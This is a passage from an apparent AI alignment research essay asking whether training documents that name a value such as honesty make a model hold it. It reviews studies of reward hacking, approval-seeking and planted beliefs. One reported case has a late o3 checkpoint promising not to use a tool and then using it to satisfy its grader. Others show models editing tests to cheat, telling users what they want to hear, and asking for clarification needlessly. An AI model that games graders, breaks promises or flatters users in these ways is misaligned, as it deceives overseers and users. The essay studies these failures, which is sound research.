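Hu and colleagues kept the topic of their documents the same and changed the claim. In one set of documents, Claude never engages in reward hacking. In the other, it always does when it has the chance. Both sets used words about AI and reward hacking with similar frequency. They then gave the models tasks meant to elicit cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a telephone with known faults.

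The largest model in the main series cheated in 4.7% of cases before this training. The documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate to 9.1%, and those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. The changes are modest, and two of the smaller models each responded to only one of the two sets. Still, topic alone cannot explain these results, because the two sets share a topic but moved behaviour in opposite directions.

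The documents also affected behaviour not closely related to their content. After a short stage of further training that taught only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the pro-cheating documents was more likely to tell users who stated their political views what they wanted to hear, and the one trained on the opposite documents was less likely to. More realistic post-training weakened all these effects and removed the most serious ones.

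A result from OpenAI points the other way. Its researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose well, and a second copy on as many in which they choose badly. Both copies then received reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the two differed as expected. On most of the more realistic conversational tests, they scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy trained without such documents. In one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on bad choices did better. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient, and that the choices described in them mattered less.

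The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Hu and colleagues' documents were about Claude by name, while OpenAI's were about invented systems that the trained model had little reason to identify with. OpenAI also did much more training between the documents and the test. A developer who wants the claim to matter would do well to make it about the model being trained, but OpenAI's result shows that an improvement after training on good documents is, by itself, weak evidence that the model learned the claim. Testing that requires a comparison with documents that make the opposite claim, and Kutasov and colleagues report no such comparison for the constitution.

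*Alignment midtraining for animals* offers further evidence on both points. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about animal welfare and scored it on 26 questions that call for moral reasoning about animals. To control for the general effects of document training, they used documents about urban density from a matched process. The model scored 55.7% with the animal documents and 44.8% with the control documents. The animal documents also increased the model's compassion towards humans, whom they never mentioned, so the model seems to have learned something broader than a rule about animals.

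One experiment tested attribution by comparing two versions of the documents. Both praised concern for animals, but only one added that such concern comes naturally to well-trained AI assistants. That version made the model noticeably more compassionate.

The study's most striking figures are harder to interpret. Before any further training, a model trained on documents scored 77%, and one trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. But the documents also had the advantage of containing about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After 5,000 unrelated training examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%.

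### Naming compared with describing

Hardly any of this evidence comes from training on statements that only name a value. The affordability documents explained at length why an assistant would care about prices. The spec behind the blackmail results contained several arguments about self-preservation. The animal documents showed respected institutions taking animal welfare into account and doing well as a result, without stating that one should care about animals. The researchers thought this approach was less likely to teach the model a set of phrases.

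Documents that describe a value at such length rely much less on its name. The argument that a name selects the concept is about a developer who writes only "the assistant values honesty". Most of the experiments support also explaining what honesty requires and why it matters.

Li and colleagues' comparison of three specs with the same five rules gives some idea of how much a description adds. The first spec stated only the rules. The second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third, about as long as the second, divided the rules into more detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment more than the rules alone did.

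The bare rules had a side effect that Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse in Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specs were of similar length, and the amount of training text was the same for all three, so the advantage of explanations over subrules does not come from additional text. A reason narrows down what would count as breaking a rule. Even the bare rules gave the model far more information than the names of five values would have. Google DeepMind researchers similarly suspected, based on their failures, that a short list of traits worked worse than a document that also explained how to weigh them, but they never tested this directly.

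A later study found much less benefit from reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught GPT-OSS-20B one of three constitutions with the same rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. The first constitution gave no reason for the rules. In the second, the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. In the third, the other rules follow from a commitment to America. For example, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American systems.

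The models learned these reasons well enough to report them. When the researchers asked the models why they had made a choice, the one with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with the American rationale cited benefits to America. But after further training that rewarded breaking the rules, all three models were about equally harmful, and they argued about equally often that the rule against harm did not apply. On Li and colleagues' account, the model with a value behind its rules should have argued this less often.

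Several things weaken the conflict between the studies. Khursheed and colleagues trained each constitution only once, and they looked for differences mainly after reward had pushed every model towards the same misconduct. Most of their tests also concerned behaviour that the shared rules already covered, whereas the cheese experiment tested models on paintings and politics, where only the stated reason gave any guidance. The American rationale is also a poor reason to avoid harm, because it gives a model no objection to harming someone if nobody would trace the harm to an American system. A reason that mentions what other people will think of the model may protect a rule no better than no reason.

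The other results still need to be read with caution, because Khursheed and colleagues found that a model can state the reason it was taught, in its own words and in answer to a new question, without that reason measurably affecting what it does.

None of these studies varied the name and the description independently. Doing so for honesty would take at least three sets of documents. The first would use the word "honest" constantly but describe no cases. The second would describe an assistant that volunteers bad news and redraws misleading charts, without using "honest" or its synonyms. The third would apply the word "honest" to an assistant that always says what its reviewers will accept. If the name determines which concept the model learns, the first set should produce a model that redraws the investors' chart, and the third should produce some conflict between the word and the conduct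 described. If the description mostly determines the concept, the third set should produce a model that seeks approval and calls this honesty.

Lampinen and colleagues' agents come closest to learning from a name alone, because the sentences that steered them did little more than mention a texture or a shape. But the agents could see textures and shapes, and they had many labelled examples from which to learn the words.

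### Two values that are harder to tell apart

Affordability and America are convenient values to study because they often favor different products. Someone who values affordability would choose a cheap Italian scooter over an expensive American motorcycle, while someone who values America would choose the motorcycle, and there are thousands of similar pairs. Anyone can look up the prices and countries of origin, so the researchers could score every choice without relying on the model or each other's judgement.

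Honesty and approved honesty, by contrast, differ only where the overseers are mistaken. The low rates of blackmail do not help to distinguish them, because an assistant that cares about people has reason to avoid blackmail, and so does one that cares about its overseers' opinion, since any overseer who found out would object.

The cheese experiment also fits an approval reading. If a model had gathered from the affordability documents that its developers wanted an assistant that liked affordable things, and had learned to be whatever they wanted, it would also have chosen the cheaper painting. With the other documents, it would have become pro-American. The experiment shows that documents can determine which of two preferences a model displays, but not whether the model prefers affordable things or prefers to be what the people who wrote the documents would like.

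The reasons in the training text often don't settle which concept a model learns either. The instructions that produced Kutasov and colleagues' best transcripts describe an assistant that is "deeply opposed to deception" and that also lets humans make the final decision. In one resulting transcript, the assistant declines to falsify performance data and mentions both its opposition to deception and a warning that unauthorised changes are grounds for termination. A model trained on this passage could learn to care about the falsehood, the warning, or both. After training on the advice data, a model that refused to blackmail an engineer called blackmail a betrayal of basic ethical principles and added that it needed to show it would accept oversight.

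Hu and colleagues' documents about an honest Claude included a wrong reason for behaving well, namely that following the user's intent is always the most efficient way to maximise reward. After training on these documents, the researchers' largest model cheated less often, but the share of its replies that contained reasoning about how to obtain reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. The researchers attribute the increase to the claim about reward. So in a small number of cases, the documents had taught the model to behave well for the sake of the reward.

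## The approval reading: the word may attach to what overseers endorse

Hu and colleagues' documents gave reward as a reason for behaving well, and a small share of their model's replies repeated that reason. Documents about honesty might have the same effect without mentioning reward, because most of what people write about honest AI is probably praise, complaint or demand. A company says its assistant is honest, a customer complains that it isn't, and a policy writer calls for more honesty. These writers judge honesty by how replies look to them, since hardly any can check what the network represents as true, so they would also call an approval-seeking model honest.

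The objection can be put more exactly. Let T mean that a reply is honest, E that a writer judges it honest, and W that he calls it "honest" in print. If he has only his own judgement to go on, then

P(W | T, E) = P(W | E).

Knowing whether the reply really was honest helps a network predict the word only by helping it predict the writer's judgement, so it adds nothing once the network can predict that judgement.

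The same is true of text about people, but the judgement is often better informed, because novelists decide what their characters believe, and nobody who reviews a real chatbot can do that. A network might therefore learn the ordinary concept of honesty from stories about people, but learn to treat the word in text about assistants mostly as a sign that somebody was satisfied. Stories about fictional AIs are an exception, because the writer also decides what the AI believes, and that may be one reason Anthropic's stories helped.

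### The diamond and the camera

The contrast behind this objection comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to predict well it keeps an internal model of the room. The developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the internal model and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train the reporter on cases where people can work out the answer.

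A reporter could pass this training by reporting whether the diamond is there according to the AI's internal model. It could do equally well by reporting whether a person watching the footage would believe the diamond is there. The answers differ if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. A reporter using the first method answers that the diamond is gone, while one using the second answers that it is still there, because the person would believe that.

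The developers in this story use the word "diamond" in their question, but that does not determine which reporter they get. The word got its meaning from people's answers, which recorded what those people believed. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator is a later version of the second reporter.

A pretrained language model has a head start. Before anyone trains it to report on a vault, it has been trained on many sentences containing "diamond", including many stories of theft in which the narrator knows where the stone went. This might well be enough for diamonds. It helps less with the honesty of AI systems, because so few writers have known whether a system was being honest.

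### Wanting, tending and preferring

A developer can choose how to phrase the documents, and the choice affects which variable they name. Applied to honesty, the three phrasings that Kutasov and colleagues tried come out roughly as follows:

| Sentence | What it describes | How it could be true of an approval-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wants Claude to be honest | The company's wishes | Its motives do not affect what the company wants |
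| Claude tends to be honest | The assistant's conduct | Honest replies usually win approval |
| Claude prefers to be honest | The assistant's motives | It prefers honesty as a means to approval |

Of these sentences, the one about what Anthropic wants is the worst for a developer who hopes for the value reading. It mentions honesty only as something Anthropic wants. A network that learned the sentence perfectly would have learned a fact about Anthropic, and getting from that fact to the assistant's conduct takes a further assumption. The obvious candidate is that the assistant does what Anthropic wants, which is the approval reading.

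The sentence about tendencies fits any assistant that has behaved honestly so far, whatever its motive. Only the sentence about preferences describes a motive, and it doesn't specify whether the preference depends on the overseers' approval. An office worker who arrives on time because the manager is watching does prefer to arrive on time. To specify this, the sentence would need another clause about what the assistant would prefer if its overseers felt differently.

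Kutasov and colleagues turned each set of documents into questions and answers and trained separate models on the two formats. Whichever phrasing they used, the models trained on documents did better on factual recall and on avoiding made-up claims. The difference between formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. These results concern how well models absorbed the constitution and don't indicate whether different phrasings produced different motives.

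Two details of how Anthropic generated its documents bear on motive. One favors the approval reading, and the other counts against it. The instructions to the model that wrote the documents described a world in which the constitution determines how Claude models "are expected to think, behave, and prioritize", so someone's expectations underlie the whole set. But in the same instructions, Anthropic also asked for a range of tones, with some documents neutral about the constitution and some critical of it. A critical document can describe honesty without endorsing it, as when a columnist complains that Claude insisted on putting the bad quarter in the slides.

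The researchers also found that documents worked better than the other kinds they tried when they imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution the way a student might discuss their country's. They suspect that it helps a model to explore the content through discussion instead of receiving it as instructions. If so, discussion may have another advantage under the approval reading, since it is less obviously a record of what the company wants.

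### Setting the grader against the developers

None of this shows that real models track approval, and their ordinary behavior rarely reveals whether they do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) address this problem by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes about its grader. The more the model's behavior changes in response, the more reward-seeking they consider it.

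Capable models tend to recognize when a sentence about the grader has been put in the prompt to change their beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the project, includes one exchange in which a model sides with the users because it predicts that graders will reward that choice, and another in which the model treats the grader's stated preference as a trap. The researchers therefore used synthetic documents to train the beliefs into the models.

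The first tests used matters of coding style that nobody has a moral view about, such as whether Python code should build a list with an explicit loop or a comprehension, a compact one-line form. Each set of documents described what an authority prefers and contained about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The authorities were an automated OpenAI grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European regulation. The documents never showed an AI following these preferences, because a model could then have imitated that AI.

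Early versions of the experiment described one authority at a time. The researchers tested this method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and could not identify which one, because the models shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The reason was visible in the models' written reasoning. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

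The researchers call this *belief transfer*. It also affects models that don't aim to please graders. A model that aims to help its users might reasonably infer that if graders like comprehensions, users do too. Højmark and colleagues also raise the possibility that thousands of documents about comprehensions simply make comprehensions more salient to the model.

Their solution was to describe two authorities who disagree. In one copy of the model, the documents have the grader G preferring a feature f and another authority D preferring its opposite. In a second copy they have the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's code shows the feature, the measure is

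gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

The documents describe both the users' wishes and the grader's, so a model that serves its users no longer has to infer their wishes from the grader's. Both copies were also trained on equal amounts of text about both styles, so familiarity should affect them equally and cancel out when the copies are compared.

This version worked much better. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which authority each of the three models had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the original model, gpt-oss-120b, already leaning towards the grader. The trained model had still moved towards users compared with the original, so the method seems more reliable for measuring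 changes than for determining whom a model serves.

### A broken promise

The researchers mainly studied a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They took four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of the run. From each checkpoint they trained 36 versions, one for each combination of a pair of authorities, one of three matters of style, and one of two directions. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

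They then replaced coding style with honesty. In the test, the assistant can finish a programming task only with a particular file-editing tool. To get the necessary access rights, it first has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents has the grader rewarding completion at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set exchanges their preferences. Four simple kinds of assistant would behave differently across the two conditions:

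| Assistant | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Values honesty | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| Follows the grader | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Follows the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Cares only about finishing | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| *Early o3 checkpoint* | *Broke it in 40% of runs* | *Broke it in 24% of runs* |
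| *Late o3 checkpoint* | *Broke it in 87% of runs* | *Broke it in 9% of runs* |

Changing the documents multiplied the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 2, and the late checkpoint's by about 68.

Assuming that each run came from one of the four simple assistants gives a rough estimate of the shift. In the late checkpoint, the grader-followers and finishers together make up 87% of runs, and the leadership-followers and finishers together make up 9%. The grader-followers alone must then account for between 78% and 87% of runs, and the honest assistant for between 4% and 13%. By the same arithmetic, the grader-followers account for between 16% and 40% of runs in the early checkpoint, and the honest assistant for between 36% and 60%.

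Real models do not divide up like this, and the rates themselves are less reliable than the gaps between them. Both sets of documents emphasize honesty and promises, and both pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before the extra training. Each rate also comes from a single trained copy, tested about 300 times. In a second test, where the model is penalized unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

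These results don't quite match what the approval reading predicts. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any lie as a failure. It considers admitting that it can't complete the task, but reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail that answer, so it decides to make the promise and break it. It calls this "explicit deception". The researchers chose the transcript for display, so it may not be typical. Still, if the model's concept of honesty had been "whatever the grader endorses", it would have had no reason to call its plan deception.

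The late checkpoint could apparently identify what honesty required but did something else. Of the four premises, naming seems to hold here and control has failed. The outcome for users is much the same as if naming had failed, but a developer would need a different fix, because a sharper definition of honesty would not help a model that already applies the word correctly.

The experiment also splits the approval reading in two, since graders and developers both oversee a model and the word may attach to what either group endorses. The late checkpoint distinguished what its grader would pass from what its developers wanted, and mostly acted on what the grader would pass.

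How far the result generalises is uncertain, because it comes from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents repeatedly before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed. The attempt does at least show that reinforcement learning of this type does not always produce a measurable effect.

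Two other models fit the original finding. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style feature, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b showed an average gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward less thoroughly than gpt-oss-120b.

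### Documents that make approval the goal

Documents that describe approval can also attach an assistant to it directly. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues did this on purpose in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), to create a model with a secret goal that teams of investigators could practise finding. Their documents described odd preferences of reward models, the programs that score replies during training. One was for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged there. They then trained the model to cater to some of these preferences, and it also catered to others that appeared only in the documents.

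Kutasov and colleagues cite this experiment, in which training gave a model an approval-seeking character, as a precedent for their own. They used the same technique to give Claude a good character, hoping that training on documents about a few of its traits would likewise bring out the rest.

A description of what reward models score highly, followed by a few examples, selected a goal that generalised to new cases. An advocate of naming could reasonably hope that a description of honesty would do the same. However, each of those examples was strong evidence for approval-seeking over ordinary helpfulness, since nobody who only wanted to cook well would put chocolate in a fish stew. Examples of honest conduct rarely provide such evidence against approval-seeking.

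Without such examples, documents that Hu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote about a Claude driven to maximise reward had only a modest effect on cheating, even though the researchers had added facts to strengthen the connection between thinking about reward and cheating. These additions made the set about 60% larger than the opposite one, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million.

### Why varied training may favour the grader

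The o3 run had no documents of this kind, so something else must have made the late checkpoint so attentive to its grader. The most likely explanation is selection, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to accompany high-scoring replies, including traits the score doesn't measure.

An equation from evolutionary biology, named after George Price, describes the process. Let z be 1 if a reply shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies the reply's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The trait's frequency then changes by

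Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w. Suppose that 10% of replies involve reasoning about the grader, and that an update multiplies those by 1.1 and the rest by 1. The covariance is 0.009 and w̄ is 1.01, so the trait rises from 10% to about 10.9%. A few dozen updates like that would make it the norm, although nobody rewarded reasoning about graders as such.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation, first in a small artificial system where only a hidden quality earns reward and the experimenters control the correlation between that quality and a separate trait. As the equation predicts, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no reply showed the trait, its frequency could not change, however useful the trait might have been. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who hopes to start with an assistant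 that never reasons about its grader. But a network trained on internet text has already been exposed to the concept of a grader, and in practice the developer can make such reasoning rare but cannot eliminate it.

Variety matters because traits differ in how widely they apply. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If a developer spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced about 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, that falls to about 10. The habit of asking what the grader will check can be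 reinforced by all 10,000 updates in either case. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion from a simpler model.

Honesty and "do what the user means" are also general habits, so variety should help them too, but they earn less reward than grader-following wherever graders judge badly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training could favour for this reason, and that it is far from certain that any of them will emerge. Developers can also reduce the advantage of grader-following. In inoculation prompting, for example, they tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so a model that does as it is asked earns about as much as one that seeks reward.

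### Whether documents about honesty would escape this

A defender of naming can reasonably reply that o3's grader-following grew during reinforcement learning, in a model that had received no documents about its own values. Højmark and colleagues used documents only to measure the grader-following. Their study doesn't show that training a model on "the assistant prefers honesty" makes it follow graders, and such documents are supposed to prevent grader-following.

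This seems right, but every training sentence in the study was of the "Anthropic wants" kind, with OpenAI in Anthropic's place. The study therefore does show that such sentences inform a model that already follows its grader about what the company wants. The late checkpoint had read that the leadership demanded honesty and recalled this in at least one run, but it usually broke its promise anyway when it believed that the grader wanted the task done. A developer whose documents consist mostly of the company's wishes should not expect better from a similar model.

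Belief transfer could also make documents about honesty appear to teach a model to value honesty when they don't. Suppose a model that cares only about its grader reads 40,000 documents about how much its developers prize honesty. If all it knows about the grader is that the developers built it, it can reasonably infer that the grader probably rewards honesty, and so behave honestly. The models trained to please OpenAI's leadership drew a less direct inference, from European law to the leadership's taste in Python. The same process could explain why a model improves after reading about a value, unless the experiment also controls what the model believes about its grader. Neither Li and colleagues' cheese experiment nor Kutasov and colleagues' work on the constitution controlled those beliefs.

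The other reply is that documents can describe cases where honesty and approval diverge, such as an assistant that keeps its promise and fails the unit tests. Such documents shifted the odds in the earlier calculation, but those odds were for a model still undecided between the readings. The o3 documents described a conflict between honestly admitting failure and completing the task, and the late checkpoint used them to work out what the grader would pass. This may be because those documents recorded what two authorities wanted and never what the assistant itself preferred. It may also be because they came after the reinforcement learning.

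An extension of the same method could test both replies. Researchers would train some copies of a model on documents in which the assistant prefers honesty and keeps its word even when doing so loses the grader's approval. They would train other copies on documents about an unrelated subject. Each copy would also be trained on one of the two contrasting sets about the grader and the leadership, mixed in with the other documents so that neither lesson overrides the other.

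If the honesty documents work only by belief transfer, their effect should disappear, because a model that knows directly what its grader rewards doesn't need to guess it from what its developers admire. A copy of the late checkpoint would then still break its promise in about 87% of runs in one condition and 9% in the other. If the documents have given the assistant a value of its own, both rates should be low. If they have partly succeeded, the gap between the rates should be smaller.

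Ruling out a model that follows its developers would require a further condition, in which the grader and the leadership both want the task finished and only the assistant's own preference favours keeping the promise. An assistant that still kept its word could not be doing so to please either of them. It could be pleasing whoever really wrote the documents, if it had worked out that the conflict was invented. Højmark and colleagues expect that more capable models may come to notice beliefs planted in them, and this kind of test would then stop working.

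## The stereotype and wording readings: the word may attach to typical features or to talk

An assistant could ignore its overseers' opinions entirely and still not be honest, because it had learned to associate the word "honesty" with something else. On the stereotype reading, it has learned what honest people are usually like, which changes its conduct in typical cases but misleads it in unusual ones. On the wording reading, it has learned how honest people talk, which changes little besides what it says.

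Two earlier examples and an interview are enough to tell these failures apart. A coding assistant that has to report failed tests faces a typical occasion for honesty. The excellent short story is an atypical occasion, because the truth is welcome. In the interview, someone asks the assistant what it values.

| What the assistant has learned | Reports the failed tests | Praises the excellent story | Says that it values honesty |
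|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The typical honest character | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| The vocabulary of honesty | Only if it did before training | Only if it did before training | Yes |

The interview can't distinguish the three assistants, since they all give the same answer. On a test made up of typical cases, the third assistant would fail but the second would pass.

Models trained on a value do seem to learn traits that usually accompany it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. One explanation is that empathetic people often avoid contradicting a friend, and the models learned the other typical traits of such people along with the empathy.

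### How "if X then Y" becomes "always Y"

A failure of this kind occurred when Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain good traits. One was "appropriate agency", which includes asking for clarification when a request is unclear. The researchers generated conversations in which a user's question left out something important and the assistant asked about it. Each conversation looked reasonable by itself, but after training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

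The researchers describe data of the form "if X then Y", where X is a situation in which the trait Y would naturally show. If too much of the data has this form, a network can reduce its prediction error by learning "always do Y". For example, if every question in a dataset is unclear, a network that never checks for clarity predicts the replies just as well as one that does.

Suppose that a share q of the training questions are unclear, and that the assistant asks for clarification only on those. A network that ignores clarity can do no better than assign probability q to a clarifying question every time. Checking for clarity reduces its loss by an average of H(q) bits per conversation, where H is the function used earlier to measure the value of tracking truth in pretraining. The reduction is zero when every question is unclear, 0.08 bits when one question in a hundred is clear, and 0.47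 bits when one in ten is. A few clear questions with ordinary answers therefore make the condition worth learning as well as the behaviour.

The "1+1" failure came from demonstrations, so it is not direct evidence against training on documents. But the researchers apply the same explanation to documents. They generated their early documents from a short list of traits, and they suspect that this forced the traits into conversations where they didn't belong.

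The same reasoning applies fairly easily to honesty. Developers writing documents about a trait usually start from situations in which the trait matters. For honesty, these tend to involve unwelcome truths, such as a bad quarter or a cracked bridge, rather than routine facts like a museum's opening hours. If the assistant delivers bad news every time a document calls it honest, "deliver bad news" fits the documents as well as "be honest" does. A model that learned to deliver bad news would give even an excellent short story a poor review.

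Documents have one advantage over demonstrations. A demonstration trains the assistant's replies word by word, including how they open and how long they run, whereas a newspaper article about an assistant contains few such replies. Google DeepMind's researchers mention this benefit, but their documents had repetitive patterns too. In an early set, a character would often criticise Gemini and then realise that Gemini had been right. The researchers thought this gave the model being trained a muddled signal. They later told the model that wrote the documents to avoid such conversions and vague corporate praise.

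They also tested whether surface patterns in the demonstrations explained the model's better conduct. Many of the assistant's replies opened by validating the user's feelings, and many others with a one-sentence verdict on the user's premise. The researchers retrained the model without the conversations that showed the first pattern, then separately without those that showed the second. Validating openings fell from 26% to 20% of its replies, and verdicts from 52% to 41%. They had suspected that validating openings led the model, when it played a therapist, to go along with a client's delusions. But both retrained models confirmed delusions about as often as the one trained on all the conversations, and all three did much better than a model trained without any of this data. The model had picked up these stylistic habits, but its improvement doesn't seem to have depended on them. The filtering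 removed only part of each habit, so this is not a strong test.

### Values and surface features in the same examples

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when a value and a surface feature fit the same examples equally well. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain treatments, and by coincidence all of these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the surface feature will recommend another family doctor.

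The benchmark contains thousands of artificial cases like this. A model reads up to 40 choices by one user, who might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The researchers then swap the styles, so that the harmless tool is informal and the fair one is formal, and ask the model which the user would choose. The nine models tested followed the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. More examples made no difference, as Bayes' rule would predict. The rate also varied between values, and "fidelity", which the researchers treat as the counterpart of honesty, had one of the two lowest.

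Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason before answering lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning kept returning to the surface features. But in a separate check, models that were told which values were involved matched them to choices with high accuracy. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer an unstated value from a pattern of choices. This is good evidence for naming values, since it suggests that models can apply a value they have been told about even when they would have missed it in examples.

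The benchmark tests learning from a prompt, not from training, and its models are now old (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are among the newest). Following the surface feature is also not clearly a mistake, because the choices fit both explanations and some people do care about formal prose. The benchmark measures which explanation a model favors by default. A model that favors the surface feature may well learn bluntness if it trains on documents that always pair honesty with bluntness.

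### A stereotype of AI assistants

In the sentence "the assistant values honesty", the word "assistant" can also attach to a stereotype. A network's training data includes a lot of text about AI assistants in general, so the network may treat the sentence as another statement about them.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic in this way. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations. One recorded, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the models to predict the rates. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's actual behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

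| Source of the prediction | From a description of the situation | From the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about them than when it was about AI agents in general. Putting "you" in the question mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped a little, but it also changed the behaviour, so their answers partly described how they behaved before the training.

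Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. If so, documents about an honest assistant may mostly add to that picture. The model will then describe itself as honest whether or not its conduct has changed, so a developer should give little weight to an answer such as "I would never mislead you".

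The documents may still change conduct. Someone can be honest without being able to estimate how often he lies. A generic picture of assistants may also influence a model that represents itself as a typical one, which could explain why describing concern for animals as natural to AI assistants helped.

### Reciting a trait before showing it

At first, Google DeepMind's project also produced models that fit the wording reading. To measure what a model had learned about the intended traits, the researchers asked it abstract questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored each point in its answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched a trait on their list. Training on documents raised these scores much more than training on demonstrations alone. But the first models trained on documents recalled the traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

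Google DeepMind's early models show that recall can improve without conduct improving, and Baines and colleagues likewise trained models that could recite a charter without following it. Anthropic, however, had taken the correlation between recall and good conduct across its models as a sign that they were internalising its constitution. A model might recite values without following them because a trait's name has attached only to a way of talking, or because the model has learned what the trait means but has not connected it to its own replies. Asking the model to list its values can't distinguish these explanations.

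Google DeepMind's later models did better. The researchers chose four safety tests that differed from the training data, for example by continuing over many turns or giving the model tools. Demonstrations improved the results on all four tests, and documents improved them on most. The long conversations were useful because some failures hardly show in a single exchange. For example, a model that abandons its opinion whenever the user objects looks candid until that happens.

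A model can also bring up a value in its reasoning without expressing it in its reply. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o often raised values such as achievement and power while reasoning but took no stand on them in its reply. Prosocial values carried over to the reply more consistently, which is mildly encouraging for honesty.

### What happens to "not"

A model can also learn the opposite of what a document says. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues described an effect they call negation neglect. They wrote documents supporting six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They then added several sentences before and after each document to warn that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

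Training a large Qwen3.5 model on these documents raised its average rate of belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings, the same documents raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings had almost no effect. The researchers measured belief with 50 questions per claim, including some designed to catch a model that was only repeating phrases. The wording reading therefore doesn't fully account for the result, because the model seems to have accepted the claims.

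When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, the model mostly rejected the claims, with a belief rate of 15.3%. It evidently understood the warnings when it read them, but did not learn their content from training on the documents. The naming argument relies on a model's understanding of words, but this experiment shows that a model can understand a text and still learn something else from training on it.

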